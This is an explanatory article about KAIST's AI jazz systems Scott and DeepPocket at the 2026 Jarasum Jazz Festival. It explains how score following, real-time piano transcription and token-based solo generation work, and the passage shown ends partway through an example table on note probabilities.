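# KAIST's AI jazz players at the 2026 Jarasum Jazz Festival, and how machines improvise with people

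## What the KAIST systems did at the Jarasum Jazz Festival

From 9 to 11 October 2026, two artificial intelligence (AI) systems improvised jazz with human musicians at the Jarasum Jazz Festival in Gapyeong County, Gyeonggi Province, South Korea. Both came from Juhan Nam's Music and Audio Computing Lab (MACLab) at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). One system, Scott, takes over from a human player and performs solos on an acoustic piano with electronically controlled keys. The other, DeepPocket, generates backing parts such as bass and drums while a person plays. The two systems and twelve jazz musicians played 26 pieces in 12 performances.

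KAIST announced this on 16 October, a week after the first performance, and nearly all public information about the event comes from that announcement. Korean newspapers repeated it with small differences. A listener who was there wrote a few sentences about the AI stage in a review of the whole festival for OhmyNews, a Korean news site.

CNM's *Who's Who* (2026), a French guide to a visiting delegation of Korean music professionals, describes Jarasum as Korea's largest and most renowned jazz event, held every year since 2004. The 2026 festival was the 23rd. Its main line-up had 39 acts, according to Cineplay's *Jarasum Jazz Festival opens in October with two-time Grammy winner Nate Smith*. The AI performances had their own stage, the "Jazz AI Lounge", in the middle of the festival grounds. The 12 performances included 26 pieces, a little over two each, so the sets were probably short.

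### One tune, from lead sheet to last chorus

The two systems' task makes sense only in light of how jazz musicians normally play a tune. For example, a saxophonist, a pianist, a bassist and a drummer who have never met might want to play "Take the 'A' Train", which Billy Strayhorn wrote for Duke Ellington's band.

They need one page of music, a lead sheet, which gives the melody with chord symbols above it: C for two bars, D7 for two, then D minor 7, G7 and back to C. The 32-bar tune repeats an eight-bar phrase, moves to a contrasting eight bars called the bridge, and returns to the opening phrase. The page has no bass line, drum part or solos, and it doesn't specify which notes of each chord the pianist should play, in which octave, or when.

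After a count-in, the saxophonist plays the written melody once while the others accompany. The chord sequence then repeats until the piece ends, and each pass through it is called a chorus. The saxophonist now improvises a new melody over the same chords for one or more choruses. At 160 beats a minute, a medium-fast tempo, a chorus of this tune lasts 48 seconds. The players don't have to agree on the number of choruses beforehand. The soloist signals the end of a solo by glancing at the others, winding down a phrase, or just stopping, and somebody else takes the next solo.

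The rhythm section (here piano, bass and drums) also improvises, within narrower limits. The bassist typically plays one note per beat, choosing notes that outline the current chord and lead towards the next one. The drummer keeps time on a cymbal and adds accents around the soloist's phrases. The pianist plays occasional short chords and has to leave room for the soloist without knowing what the soloist will play next. Late in the piece, the players often trade four-bar phrases, for example between saxophone and drums, with each player picking up something from the phrase before. They finish by playing the melody again.

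The chords, their order, the length of the chorus and the written melody are set in advance. The players make up the solos, the bass line, the drumming, the spacing of the chords and the length of the performance as they go, and the tempo can drift. 유 (2026), in *“표절 꼼짝마”…전문가도 못 찾는 미세한 차이 AI가 잡는다*, a newspaper article about computer analysis of jazz pianists, similarly distinguishes composition, which supplies ideas written beforehand, from improvisation, which works ideas out spontaneously.

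A machine could play either of two roles in this band, and KAIST built a system for each. As the next soloist, it has to track which of the 32 bars the band has reached, come in on time, and play something that follows on from the last solo. In the rhythm section, it has to keep supplying notes under a person who may play anything. The press accounts don't give titles for the 26 pieces, so it is unclear how many were standards of this kind, but Scott at least worked from a score.

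### Scott at the piano

The most detailed account of Scott is *“재즈 연주자도 깜짝”…사람과 즉흥연주 하는 ‘AI 피아니스트’ 등장* (구, 2026), a report in the Korean business daily Herald Business. Scott appeared in nine pieces. As the human musicians played, the software compared their playing with the score to track their place in the piece. Scott carried on when the human pianist stopped.

The comparison with the score distinguished Scott from a backing track. In a backing track, bar 33 always starts at the same time, say, 48 seconds in, even if the band hasn't reached it. If the pianist slows down for the bridge or plays for longer than planned, the band and the recording fall out of sync, and only the band can adjust. Scott's entry depended on the position in the music, so a pianist could slow down and Scott would still come in at the right bar.

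Once it had come in, Scott generated new solos in only some of the performances, according to 구, reflecting the melody and rhythm of the player before it. The Korea Times' English-language report, *'AI artists' perform improvised music at Jarasum Jazz Festival*, describes the new solos without that restriction. The narrower version is safer to believe, because a newspaper condensing an announcement is more likely to drop a qualification than to invent one. It also makes the achievement smaller, because in the other sets Scott presumably played prepared material, timed to fit the human players. That is still hard to do live, but it is not improvisation in the sense of the saxophonist's second chorus.

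A KAIST photograph shows Scott on stage with the pianist 허대욱 (roughly, Heo Dae-uk). The OhmyNews reviewer also watched the bassist 김대호 (Kim Dae-ho) and the singer 문미향 (Moon Mi-hyang) improvise with it, and found the scene interesting. Scott takes over from a pianist, but the review does not mention whether a human pianist shared that set. Without one, Scott would have supplied all the chords as well as any solo, which is closer to accompanying than to taking a turn.

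The notes went to a Disklavier, Yamaha's acoustic piano whose keys and pedals respond to electronic commands, so the audience heard hammers striking strings and could see the keys move. The show also included an animated pianist overlaid on live camera footage.

### DeepPocket in the rhythm section

The other system, DeepPocket, analyses the notes, rhythm and speed of a person's piano playing and generates bass and drums from them in real time, according to 김 of the news agency Newspim. It played eight pieces with three pianists, 안현빈 (An Hyeon-bin), 이지영 (Lee Ji-young) and 지민도로시 (Jimin Dorothy). These romanisations are approximate, as Korean musicians often choose their own spellings.

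김 also reports that the accompaniment changed when the pianist's playing did, and that the pianist then responded to the new accompaniment. This is roughly what happens in a human trio, and it makes the result hard to judge from outside. A good pianist who hears an odd bass note can choose a next chord that makes it sound deliberate. If a set went well, the pianist deserves some of the credit for how the piano and rhythm section fit together, but nobody can tell how much without recordings of the separate parts.

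The Korea Times reported that DeepPocket played "without any prior preparation". Both Korean reports say only that it played from beginning to end without an accompaniment prepared in advance. That rules out a stored backing part, but somebody may still have given DeepPocket the chords, the tempo or the length of the chorus before the pianist sat down. A human bassist with no written bass line still has the lead sheet, and knows that the bridge of "'A' Train" starts on F. Without the chords, an accompanist has to infer the harmony from the piano and guess where it is heading, which is much harder than keeping its place in chords it already has.

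### Counting the pieces

The Korean reports cover 17 of the 26 pieces, nine with Scott and eight with DeepPocket. They omit the other nine pieces and six of the 12 musicians.

| Pieces | System | What it played | Musicians named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Scott | Piano, with new solos in some sets | 허대욱 (piano), 김대호 (bass), 문미향 (voice) |
| 8 | DeepPocket | Bass and drums | 안현빈, 이지영, 지민도로시 (all piano) |
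| 9 | Not stated | Not stated | None |

The missing pieces may explain the largest disagreement between the accounts. 김 and 구 both describe DeepPocket playing bass and drums for pianists, while The Korea Times describes it playing piano, bass and drums for pianists and guitarists. The simplest explanation that fits all three is that DeepPocket also accompanied one or more guitarists, with a piano part added, in some or all of the nine missing pieces. A guitarist might want a piano part that a pianist wouldn't need, and a reporter is unlikely to have made up the guitarists. 구 also mentions "the eight pieces with jazz pianists", which is slight evidence that there were pieces with other musicians. This is still a guess, which a set list from the festival would confirm or rule out.

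Sources also spell the names of the same two systems differently. 구 writes "Deepocket" with a single p, and Scott appears in Korean as both 스콧 and 스캇.

### Notes as data, and the cost of delay

Software can handle music as sound or as a list of notes. CD-quality sound takes 44,100 measurements a second for each of two channels, or about 176,000 bytes a second. A list of notes is usually written in MIDI (Musical Instrument Digital Interface), a standard code that records music as events. When a pianist strikes middle C on a MIDI keyboard, the instrument sends three bytes: one for "note on", one for the key (number 60), and one for how fast the key went down, on a scale up to 127. Another short message marks the release. Even a pianist playing ten notes a second produces only about 60 bytes a second.

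MIDI keeps a surprising amount of the music, though it leaves out the tone of the instrument and the sound of the room. 유 reports on a study by researchers at Cambridge and Queen Mary University of London, who converted 84 hours of recordings by 20 famous jazz pianists, including Bill Evans and Thelonious Monk, into MIDI. Their best model correctly identified the pianist 94.4 percent of the time from the notes alone. Harmony was the best single clue, ahead of rhythm and melody.

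MIDI also suits live systems, because a model that reads and writes notes processes far less data than one that works with sound. *Generative AI on the edge* (Vuagniaux, Fragnère and colleagues, 2025) describes an accompanist of this type. It takes in a melody as MIDI, continues the music with a small network from the same family as those used in early chatbots, and produces an accompaniment in real time. MIDI suits the Disklavier too, since a mechanical piano needs a list of keys and speeds. Guitars and voices are harder to handle. An ordinary guitar produces sound rather than note events, so software has to recover the notes first, which takes time and introduces errors.

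Latency is the delay between a player's action and the system's audible response. It builds up as the computer captures the note, analyses it, calculates a reply and sends that to an instrument, which then has to sound it. Human musicians cope easily with small delays, because sound takes about three milliseconds to travel a metre and they always hear a drummer five metres away about 15 milliseconds late. But larger delays disrupt the rhythm. At 160 beats a minute, a beat lasts 375 milliseconds, and jazz players commonly split it into a long note of about 250 milliseconds and a short one of about 125. A bass note that arrives 100 milliseconds late has missed its beat by most of a short note, and to a listener the bassist seems unable to keep time.

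A faster computer helps only up to a point. A bassist who waited to hear the pianist's chord before choosing a note would be late even with instant reflexes, because the two should sound together. The accompanist has to choose a note before hearing the chord it should fit. For this reason, *ReaLJam* (2025), a system in which a person plays a melody through a web page while a model adds chords, treats anticipation and synchronization as challenges in their own right. The problem was harder for DeepPocket than for Scott, because a soloist waiting for a turn has perhaps half a minute of the other player's music to prepare from and one entrance to get right, while an accompanist has to anticipate the other player at every beat.

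### Credit, aims and missing details

The newspaper reports credit both systems to Nam's team at KAIST, while OhmyNews credits Scott to joint research by MACLab and a company called Studio Meta K. These accounts are compatible, since a university's announcement will naturally emphasise its own part. VentureSquare's *Studio MetaK selected as a "Scale-Up Tips"* describes the company as a producer of AI-made video for films, dramas and advertisements that also makes virtual humans, whose voices, faces and movements it synchronises by computer. The profile doesn't mention musical software. KAIST probably made the part of Scott that plays, and Studio Meta K probably helped make the figure that the audience saw. The reviewer's comparison of Scott with Joe Gardner, the jazz pianist in Pixar's film *Soul*, would fit that division, but no source states who did what.

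KAIST's Sumi Jo Performing Arts Research Center also lists Yamaha as a supporter from 2023 to 2026. The center is named after the soprano whom the team's AI piano accompanied in 2023. The news page of the KAIST Music and Audio Computing Lab records a visit to Yamaha's research site in Yokohama in November 2025 for the midterm review of a joint industry project. Whether that project contributed to Scott is not public.

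Nam told The Korea Times that the team wants to develop AI from a mere tool into "a musical partner that can exchange creative inspiration with human musicians". The lab's standing mission statement is more modest, describing music generation "to assist human creativity", which is what a tool does. The uses the team expects, as 구 lists them, fall somewhere between the two and include concerts, composition, personalised music teaching and an ensemble partner for musicians who practise alone. The practice partner seems the nearest to practical use, since a pianist at home can stop and start again when the bass goes wrong, which is not possible in a concert.

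It is unknown whether any of the 12 musicians would call Scott or DeepPocket a partner. The Herald Business headline says the AI pianist startled jazz players, but the article quotes no jazz players, only Nam. In OhmyNews, a listener praised the festival's openness to AI as much as the playing.

No technical paper on Scott or DeepPocket had turned up by early December 2026. The public accounts omit the architecture of both systems, the music that the team trained them on, their latency on stage, and what human operators did during the sets. The operators' role may matter most for judging how independently the systems played. KAIST has used human operators before. The concert programme of ISMIR (2023), an international conference on music and computing, lists the MACLab student Jiyun Park as the developer and operator of the software that followed the lyrics in a performance. An operator at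 Jarasum might have only started the program, or might also have chosen the bar at which Scott came in or corrected the software after it lost its place, and all of these would have looked the same to the audience.

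## How a machine hears the players and finds its place in the tune

Before Scott could play at Jarasum, it had to work out where the band was in the tune by comparing the performance with the score. How its software did this is not public, but the problem is more than forty years old, and researchers in Nam's lab have published programs both for hearing the players and for finding their place in the score.

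In 1984 the computer scientist Roger Dannenberg split computer accompaniment into three tasks: recognising the notes a person plays, locating them in the score, and playing the accompaniment. *The ACCompanion* (Cancino-Chacón, Peter and colleagues, 2023), a paper about a program that accompanies a pianist in written music, credits him with this standard division of the problem. Scott needed to do the first two tasks before it could take a turn.

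### From sound to notes

A piano with sensors makes it easy for a machine to detect what a person plays. The Disklavier can record as well as play, so its sensors can send the person's notes to the software as MIDI. But pianists never strike all the notes of a chord at exactly the same instant, so the ACCompanion collects incoming notes in windows of 10 milliseconds and treats all the notes in a window as one chord.

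If the pianists at Jarasum played a keyboard with sensors, Scott could have received their notes this way. But the bassist and the singer in the OhmyNews review presumably produced only sound. To follow them, Scott would have needed microphones and transcription, which turns sound into notes. Otherwise, a person at the controls must have helped Scott follow them, or the tempo must have been fixed in advance.

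*Towards Efficient and Real-Time Piano Transcription Using Neural Autoregressive Models* (Kwon, Jeong and Nam, 2024) describes a transcription program from KAIST. The program first cuts the sound into short overlapping slices and measures how much energy each slice has at each frequency. This produces a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. Middle C on a piano appears as a stripe at about 262 vibrations a second, with more stripes at two, three and four times that frequency. Many transcription programs divide the frequency range into 229 bands, but Kwon and colleagues used 700 because that worked better in early trials.

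A neural network of the kind common in image recognition then picks out patterns in the spectrogram and sorts them into 88 groups, one for each piano key. For each key, a second network with a memory of earlier slices calculates the probability of five states: the note is starting, sounding, starting again, ending or silent. If "starting" is the most probable state for the middle C key, the program outputs a middle C. An earlier version often missed the ends of notes and held them too long, so the researchers fed back into the network how long and how loudly each note had been sounding.

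The KAIST program's output comes 320 milliseconds late because it needs six slices of sound beyond the moment it is analysing. *Streaming Piano Transcription Based on Consistent Onset and Offset Decoding* (2025) describes a newer design that also detects the sustain pedal and has a delay of 380 milliseconds. In *Exploring System Adaptations For Minimum Latency Real-Time Piano Transcription*, Hu, Peter and colleagues (2025) set 30 milliseconds as the limit for fluent playing together and tried to reduce the delay to that level.

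Software needs a long stretch of sound to tell low notes apart. The lowest A on a piano vibrates 27.5 times a second and the B flat above it about 29 times. A typical slice of 128 milliseconds separates frequencies only if they differ by at least about 8 vibrations a second, so the program has to use the overtones as well. Programs also usually centre the slice on the moment they are analysing, so they have to wait another 64 milliseconds for the slice to be complete. Hu and colleagues shifted the slices so that only 10 milliseconds of later sound went into each decision, and removed every other use of later sound from the network. Their program then found the starts of only 30 percent of notes to within 30 milliseconds, compared with 58 percent for the program they had started from, which worked on ten-second blocks.

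These figures come from recordings of solo piano, and detecting notes is harder on a festival stage. In a seminar abstract published by Télécom Paris, Nam lists room acoustics and interfering sound sources among the main technical difficulties of performing with AI. An echo keeps a note sounding after the pianist releases the key. A drum stroke adds energy at many frequencies, which can look like the start of several notes. A bass's overtones overlap with the piano's range. A microphone close to the piano reduces these problems but doesn't remove them.

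### Finding the beat

To find the beats in a list of notes and times, a beat tracker looks for a regular spacing that fits as many note starts as possible. If a pianist plays notes at 0, 0.375, 0.75, 1.0 and 1.125 seconds, a spacing of 0.375 seconds fits four of the five. The note at 1.0 is the short off-beat note of a swing rhythm. The tracker predicts the next beat at 1.5 seconds and adjusts its spacing if the player arrives early or late. It can also get the spacing wrong by a factor of two, because a spacing of 0.75 seconds also fits two of those notes.

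*A Real-Time Tempo and Meter Tracking System* (2022) adapts a method for analysing finished recordings and scores so that it works live for an improvising player. The system estimates the tempo and the metre (the number of beats in a bar) so that a machine can act in time with the rhythm.

The tempo is easier to estimate with a score, because the software can divide the seconds between two notes by the number of beats between them on the page. But the raw result is very erratic. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues show a passage from a Chopin nocturne in which the calculated tempo even becomes negative, because the pianist played two notes in the opposite order from the score. Their system therefore smooths the estimate over several notes.

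### Matching a performance to a score

Score following means working out, during a performance, which point of a written score the player has reached. Counting notes isn't enough, since one repeated or missing note would throw off the count for the rest of the piece. The usual solution is to compare many possible alignments between score and performance and keep the cheapest. One method, dynamic time warping, does this by filling in a table with the formula

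D(i,j) = cost(i,j) + min( D(i−1,j), D(i,j−1), D(i−1,j−1) )

Here i counts notes in the score and j counts notes in the performance. The cost is 0 if the two notes have the same pitch and 1 if they don't, and D(i,j) is the lowest total cost of any alignment that ends with performed note j at score note i. The three terms in the minimum correspond to the three ways to reach that point. In the first, only the score moves on a note, as when a player leaves a note out. In the second, only the performance moves on, as when a player repeats a note. In the third, both move on.

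Suppose that the score has four notes, C, D, E and G, and the pianist plays C, D, D, E, G. The columns of the table show the performance and the rows show the score:

| | C | D | D (repeated) | E | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **D** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **E** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **G** | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When the pianist repeats the D, the cost in the row for D is 0 because the pitches match. The three neighbouring totals are 2 (above), 0 (left) and 1 (diagonally above and to the left). The smallest is 0, so the new total is 0 + 0 = 0. This is the lowest number in the column, so the program reports that the pianist is still on D. When the pianist plays the E, the lowest number moves down to the row for E. A program that only counted notes would have moved to E one note too soon and reached the end of the score before the pianist did.

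A wrong note makes the pianist's place in the tune briefly uncertain. If the pianist plays F instead of the second D, the rows for D and E both total 1, and the program can't distinguish an extra note from a mistake for E. The E that follows removes the ambiguity, because its row totals 1 and every other row totals at least 2.

With a complete recording, the program can fill in the whole table and trace the best path backwards from the end. In a live performance, the later columns don't exist yet. Online time warping, which Simon Dixon introduced in 2005, therefore fills in only a window around the current position and picks the best match so far. It divides each total by the length of its path so that longer paths don't look worse just for containing more notes.

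*Pairing Real-Time Piano Transcription with Symbol-level Tracking* (Peter, Hu and Widmer, 2025) adds a penalty for timing. The program predicts when each note should arrive at the current tempo and penalizes the difference. In the best configuration, a note with the right pitch that arrives a quarter of a second early or late gets half the penalty of a wrong pitch. This helps in a tune with many repeated notes, where it is hard to tell the player's position from pitch alone.

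### Keeping several positions open

A hidden Markov model does the same job with probabilities. The "hidden" part is the player's true position, which the program can't observe directly and has to infer from the notes. The model needs the probability of moving from each position to each other one, and the probability of each note at each position. After every note, it calculates a new probability for every position:

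new probability of position s ∝ P(note at s) × the sum, over all positions r, of (old probability of r) × P(moving from r to s)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose, in the same tune, that the pianist has just played D and the program gives that note a probability of 100 percent. The program gives the pianist an 80 percent chance of moving on to E, a 10 percent chance of staying on D and a 10 percent chance of skipping to G. It also gives a player a 90 percent chance of producing the written pitch and a 2 percent chance of producing any particular wrong pitch. These numbers are made up for the example. The pianist then plays another D. Staying on D scores 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, moving to E scores 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016, and skipping to G scores 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002. Scaled to add up to 100 percent, these scores give D a probability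 of 83 percent, E 15 percent and G 2 percent. If the pianist plays E next, the probability of E rises to 99 percent.

A program that takes over from a person can use these probabilities to wait while two positions are both plausible. The ACCompanion's version adds hidden states for notes that the player inserts between written ones, and a separate part of the model estimates the tempo.

### How accurate score followers are

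*Matchmaker* (Park, Cancino-Chacón and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on the same recordings. Nam is a co-author, so the paper is probably the best public evidence of what KAIST had available about a year before Jarasum. The Matchmaker software is a free library with two versions of online time warping, one based on Dixon's method and one on Andreas Arzt's, and a hidden Markov model.

The test used 7.74 hours of classical piano music from three collections. The first has demanding pieces by several composers, the second has one pianist's recordings of 12 Mozart sonatas, and the third has 22 performances of each of four short excerpts. Matchmaker processed the recordings as sound, without transcribing them into notes. It synthesised each score as audio, reduced both score and performance to the strength of the 12 pitch classes (C, C sharp and so on, in any octave), and aligned the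 two 30 times a second. The researchers then measured how far the reported position was from the true one at every beat.

| Recordings | Method | Median error | Beats within 100 ms | Beats within 2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding pieces | Time warping (Dixon) | 97 ms | 58.5% | 89.4% |
| | Time warping (Arzt) | 91 ms | 58.3% | 92.8% |
| | Hidden Markov model | 346 ms | 22.2% | 43.8% |
| Mozart sonatas | Time warping (Dixon) | 104 ms | 51.7% | 89.4% |
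| | Time warping (Arzt) | 107 ms | 53.0% | 89.7% |
| | Hidden Markov model | 642 ms | 10.8% | 61.9% |
| Four excerpts | Time warping (Dixon) | 133 ms | 43.2% | 82.5% |
| | Time warping (Arzt) | 153 ms | 44.5% | 86.7% |
| | Hidden Markov model | 319 ms | 33.3% | 75.9% |

Arzt's version performed slightly better overall because it rechecks and corrects its recent decisions. At 160 beats a minute, its median error on the demanding pieces would be about a quarter of a beat. That is accurate enough to find the right bar, but a chord placed with that error would sound sloppy. For 7 to 13 percent of beats, the error was more than two seconds. At the same tempo that is over a bar, so the follower would effectively have lost its place.

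Live results would probably be worse. Park and colleagues ran the test as a simulation, without a room or stage equipment. They dropped recordings that a program with access to the whole performance couldn't align well, and they excluded errors above two seconds from the median. But computing added very little delay, taking about 3 milliseconds to prepare each slice of sound and less than a tenth of a millisecond to align it with time warping.

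The hidden Markov model did badly because it tended to get stuck on long notes. Park and colleagues suggest that the lack of a proper tempo model may be part of the reason, so the result is weak evidence about hidden Markov models in general. Cancino-Chacón and colleagues also found time warping much more accurate in the ACCompanion, with a median error of 61 milliseconds against 646 for the hidden Markov model. That comparison was also uneven, because the time-warping follower could use other performances of the piece, made by adding small random timing changes to the test performance itself, while the hidden Markov model had only the score.

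Peter and colleagues tested their follower on recordings of Mozart sonatas, using either notes from the piano's sensors or notes transcribed from sound. The follower stayed within 10 seconds of the right place throughout 89 percent of the performances with sensor data and 92 percent with transcription. In those performances, it placed 95 percent of notes and chords within 50 milliseconds of the right time with sensor data, but only 64 percent with transcription. Transcription errors harmed the timing much more than the position. If Scott used microphones, it could still have tracked the bar quite reliably, but it would have had more trouble timing its first note.

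Neural networks have improved score following more slowly than transcription. Pillay (2024), in *A Neural Score Follower for Computer Accompaniment of Polyphonic Musical Instruments*, trained a small network to compare a stretch of performance with a stretch of score, using MIDI files with deliberately added mistakes. Each step took the same amount of calculation, an advantage in live use. However, the system lost its place more often than an older program, and it failed altogether when the player's tempo was very different from the score's. Pillay concluded that it was not ready for practical use.

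A more recent system, *CODA* (Yang, Chen and Han, 2026), works from an image of the printed page. Its network first chooses the line of music, then the bar in that line, then the note in that bar. Yang and colleagues report the best accuracy so far among programs of this type on a standard set of piano pieces. CODA can also recover when a player repeats a section or jumps elsewhere. If the sound stops for a moment, the program stops favoring nearby positions and searches every line on the page. Yang and colleagues took this idea from an earlier study of clarinet practice, in which 59 of 63 jumps followed a silence of more than half a second.

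A jazz band gives no such signal, since it plays straight from the last bar of one chorus into the first bar of the next. But that jump always goes to the same place, so a follower can treat the chorus as a loop. The notes are a bigger problem for the follower than the jump.

### When the player leaves the page

Jazz musicians rarely play a melody exactly as written on the lead sheet. They delay notes, add others between them and leave some out. In the time-warping table above, every added note with a new pitch adds 1 to the mismatch score, so a heavily decorated melody soon looks like a series of mistakes.

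Dannenberg's scoring from 1984 is more forgiving. *AIRPiano* (Zhu and Duan, 2026) still uses a version of it in a system that follows a pianist's fingers on a tabletop. A matched note adds a point, a skipped score note subtracts a point, and an extra note has no effect. Applied to pitches, this method gives a player who decorates C, D, E, G as C, B, D, F, E, G the full four points.

The same tolerance is a weakness in an improvised solo. A soloist might play E, C, D, A, E, C, G over a C major chord without meaning to quote the melody. Because C, D, E and G occur in that order, the solo also gets four points, and the program moves through the tune by accident. A stricter program would match nothing and get stuck. *Musical Score Following and Audio Alignment* (2022), a review of the field that also presents a new score follower, lists improvised performance as a challenge and leaves thorough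 tests of it to later work.

One remedy is to follow chords instead of notes. The program compares the pitches in each bar with the chord on the lead sheet, so it can follow almost any melody that fits the chord. In "Take the 'A' Train", two bars with a prominent F sharp suggest the D7 chord in bars 3 and 4. But the opening eight-bar phrase occurs three times in the chorus, so the same chord also appears in bars 11 and 12 and in bars 27 and 28. A hidden Markov model with one state for each bar could keep all three possibilities open until the bridge begins on F in bar 17. Pianists also like to replace the written chords with others, which makes chords less reliable evidence in jazz than in a hymn.

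Another method is to ignore pitch and count beats. The chorus has 32 bars of four beats, or 128 beats. If a beat tracker has counted 300 beats since the start of the first chorus, the band has finished two choruses and 44 beats, and is about to begin bar 12 of the third. If the tracker misses one beat, every later position will be one beat behind. If it locks on to half the tempo, it will have reached only bar 17 when the band starts a new chorus. It makes sense to combine the two methods, using the beats to find the exact position and the chords to correct the count. It also helps if the musicians agree beforehand how many choruses each solo will last. No public information rules out such an arrangement at Jarasum.

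Jiang, Maezawa and Xia (2025) went further in *Improvised Performance Following in Real Time for Automatic Accompaniment*. Their system's score contains only the machine's part, and the person may improvise freely. As each note arrives, the system makes a rough guess at the player's position in the tune from the recent tempo. A neural network that also receives the machine's part then refines the guess by estimating which point in the bar the player was aiming for.

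Suppose the player reached beat 16 at 10 seconds and each beat lasts half a second. At that tempo, a note at 10.55 seconds falls at beat 17.1. Notes rarely belong a tenth of the way into a beat, so the network might place this one at beat 17. That would mean the player has slowed down, so a second component adjusts the playback. The pitch doesn't have to match any written note. Earlier improvisation followers needed more information. One by Xia and Dannenberg worked only for improvisation on a given melody and had to learn from examples of the accompaniment.

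Jiang and colleagues found that their system tracked expressive piano playing better than the methods they compared it with, even when the player varied the tempo and texture. The system seems to suit Scott's situation, since a lead sheet could supply chords for the machine's part while the human solo remained unwritten. But it builds each estimate on the previous one, so a player who drifts half a beat from the machine might leave it consistently misaligned.

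### Timing the handover

To take over from a soloist, a machine needs the current position, the tempo and a prediction of when to come in. The prediction is simple arithmetic:

entry time = current time + (beats remaining × seconds per beat)

At 160 beats a minute, a soloist who has just started the last bar of a chorus has four beats left, so the machine should enter in 1.5 seconds. The accuracy of that entry depends on the tempo estimate. If the band is actually playing at 155, a prediction made four beats ahead is 48 milliseconds early, which is audible but tolerable, while one made eight bars ahead is early by a whole beat. The machine should therefore repeat the calculation after every note and fix its entry time as late as possible.

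The transcription program that Peter and colleagues used takes 174 milliseconds, so they suggest predicting the player's position that far ahead. They also put the mechanical delay of a Disklavier at about 200 milliseconds, so the command to play has to go out before the note is due. The two delays add up to about 374 milliseconds, or roughly one beat at 160 beats a minute. With equipment like this, at that tempo, nothing the soloist does in the last beat before the handover can affect the machine's entry. If the soloist stretches that beat, the machine comes in early. Using sensors instead of microphones would cut the total delay to a little over half a beat.

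Cancino-Chacón and colleagues compared several ways of predicting when a player's next note will come in difficult classical pieces. When the program set the tempo from the latest interval between notes, its predictions were off by 4.3 seconds on average. Correcting the tempo a little after each early or late note cut the error to 82 milliseconds. Adding tempo changes from a previous performance cut it to 23 milliseconds, but that performance was again a slightly altered copy of the test. An improvised solo has no previous performance, so the 82-millisecond figure is more relevant, though timing should be easier to predict in jazz with a steady drummer than in Chopin.

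The ACCompanion's developers also report that one of them began a piece with a short chord, followed after a gap by a run of fast notes. The program misread the gap and started playing much too fast, and the pianist couldn't slow it down. They eventually left out the chord. Jazz solos often end similarly, with a few sparse notes and a pause, so the machine may have the least evidence about the tempo just before it has to enter.

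The hardest part may be deciding that the solo is over. Neither 김 nor The Korea Times explains how Scott recognised the right moment. It could have waited for silence, but soloists also pause between phrases, and at 160 beats per minute a half-second wait is longer than a beat, so Scott would have come in late. Human musicians would exchange a glance. Nam's seminar abstract lists visual processing for communication as one of the tasks of a human-AI ensemble, so Scott may have had a camera, but no report mentions one. The simplest explanation is that somebody marked the handover in the score beforehand and Scott calculated when the band would reach it. The musicians would then have known where their solos had to end.

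If Scott had been following the human pianist through the piano's keys, it lost that source of information when the pianist stopped and Scott took over. To stay with a bassist or drummer, it would have had to pick them out through a microphone that also heard its own piano. The software has a complete list of the notes it has sent to the piano and can discount them, which makes this easier. Alternatively, Scott could have held the tempo steady and let the humans follow, which good jazz musicians would do without being asked.

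## How a machine makes up a jazz piano solo

Once Scott had found its place in the tune, it had to generate a solo. According to The Korea Times, its new solos reflected the melodies and rhythms of the musicians on stage. KAIST hasn't said what kind of model produced them. Scott had to send the Disklavier a list of notes, so it probably used a symbolic model, which reads and writes notes, rather than an audio model, which reads and writes sound. Many recent symbolic models for piano generate music the way the language models behind chatbots generate text, by repeatedly predicting the next item in a sequence.

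### Turning notes into tokens

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. Music models do the same with notes. *Scaling Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Symbolic Piano Performance* (Bradshaw, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes Aria, a freely available piano model that uses three tokens for each note. The first token gives the instrument, pitch and loudness, the second gives the start time, and the third gives the length. Aria represents times in steps of 10 milliseconds and loudness in 12 levels.

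Suppose that a band plays the chords Dm7, G7 and Cmaj7 for one bar each at 160 beats a minute. This is one of the most common chord sequences in jazz, and it leads to C as the home chord. Over the Dm7, the human pianist plays a rising phrase, D, F, A, C, in swing rhythm and holds the last note to the end of the bar. In Aria's format, the phrase becomes 12 tokens:

| Note | Pitch and loudness | Start | Length |
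|---|---|---|---|
| D | Key 62, medium | 0 ms | 250 ms |
| F | Key 65, medium | 250 ms | 130 ms |
| A | Key 69, medium | 380 ms | 250 ms |
| C | Key 72, loud | 630 ms | 870 ms |

Earlier models such as Google's Music Transformer recorded the wait since the previous event instead of a start time. To find how far apart two notes were, the network had to add up the waits between them. Transformers are bad at long sums, which may be why these models' rhythm tended to become unstable. Bradshaw and colleagues noticed the problem in fast passages, so Aria counts each start time from the beginning of a five-second segment. A marker token opens each new segment.

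Five seconds at this tempo is thirteen and a third beats, so the segments don't line up with the bars. Aria's tokens contain no bars, beats or chord symbols. This lets people train the model on recordings that nobody has annotated, but it is a drawback for jazz, where the solo has to fit a fixed sequence of chords.

### Choosing the next note

Aria is a transformer, the type of neural network used in chatbots. For each new token, the network calculates how relevant every earlier token is and combines information from them accordingly, and it repeats this in 16 layers. It ends with a score for every token on the list. The program then converts the scores into probabilities:

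P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Here sᵢ is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator covers all tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and starts again. It therefore chooses a note's pitch and loudness before choosing when to play it.

During training, the network predicts each next token in real performances. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the pianist actually played, so a probability of 50 percent gives a penalty of 0.69 and one of 5 percent gives 3.0. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the average penalty. Aria has about 650 million of these numbers, and eight graphics processors took nine days to go through 60,473 hours of solo piano music 75 times. The researchers also varied the tempo by up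 to 20 percent and moved the music up or down by up to five semitones, much as jazz students practise phrases in every key.

The table below shows how the phrase and the chords could affect the first note of the second bar. To keep it short, the example allows only four notes, and its probabilities are made up.

| Next note | Phrase only | Phrase and G7 symbol | Same, temperature 0.5 | Same, temperature 1.5 |
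|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 20% | 50% | 70% | 42% |
| E | 40% | 25% | 18% | 26% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 11% | 23% |
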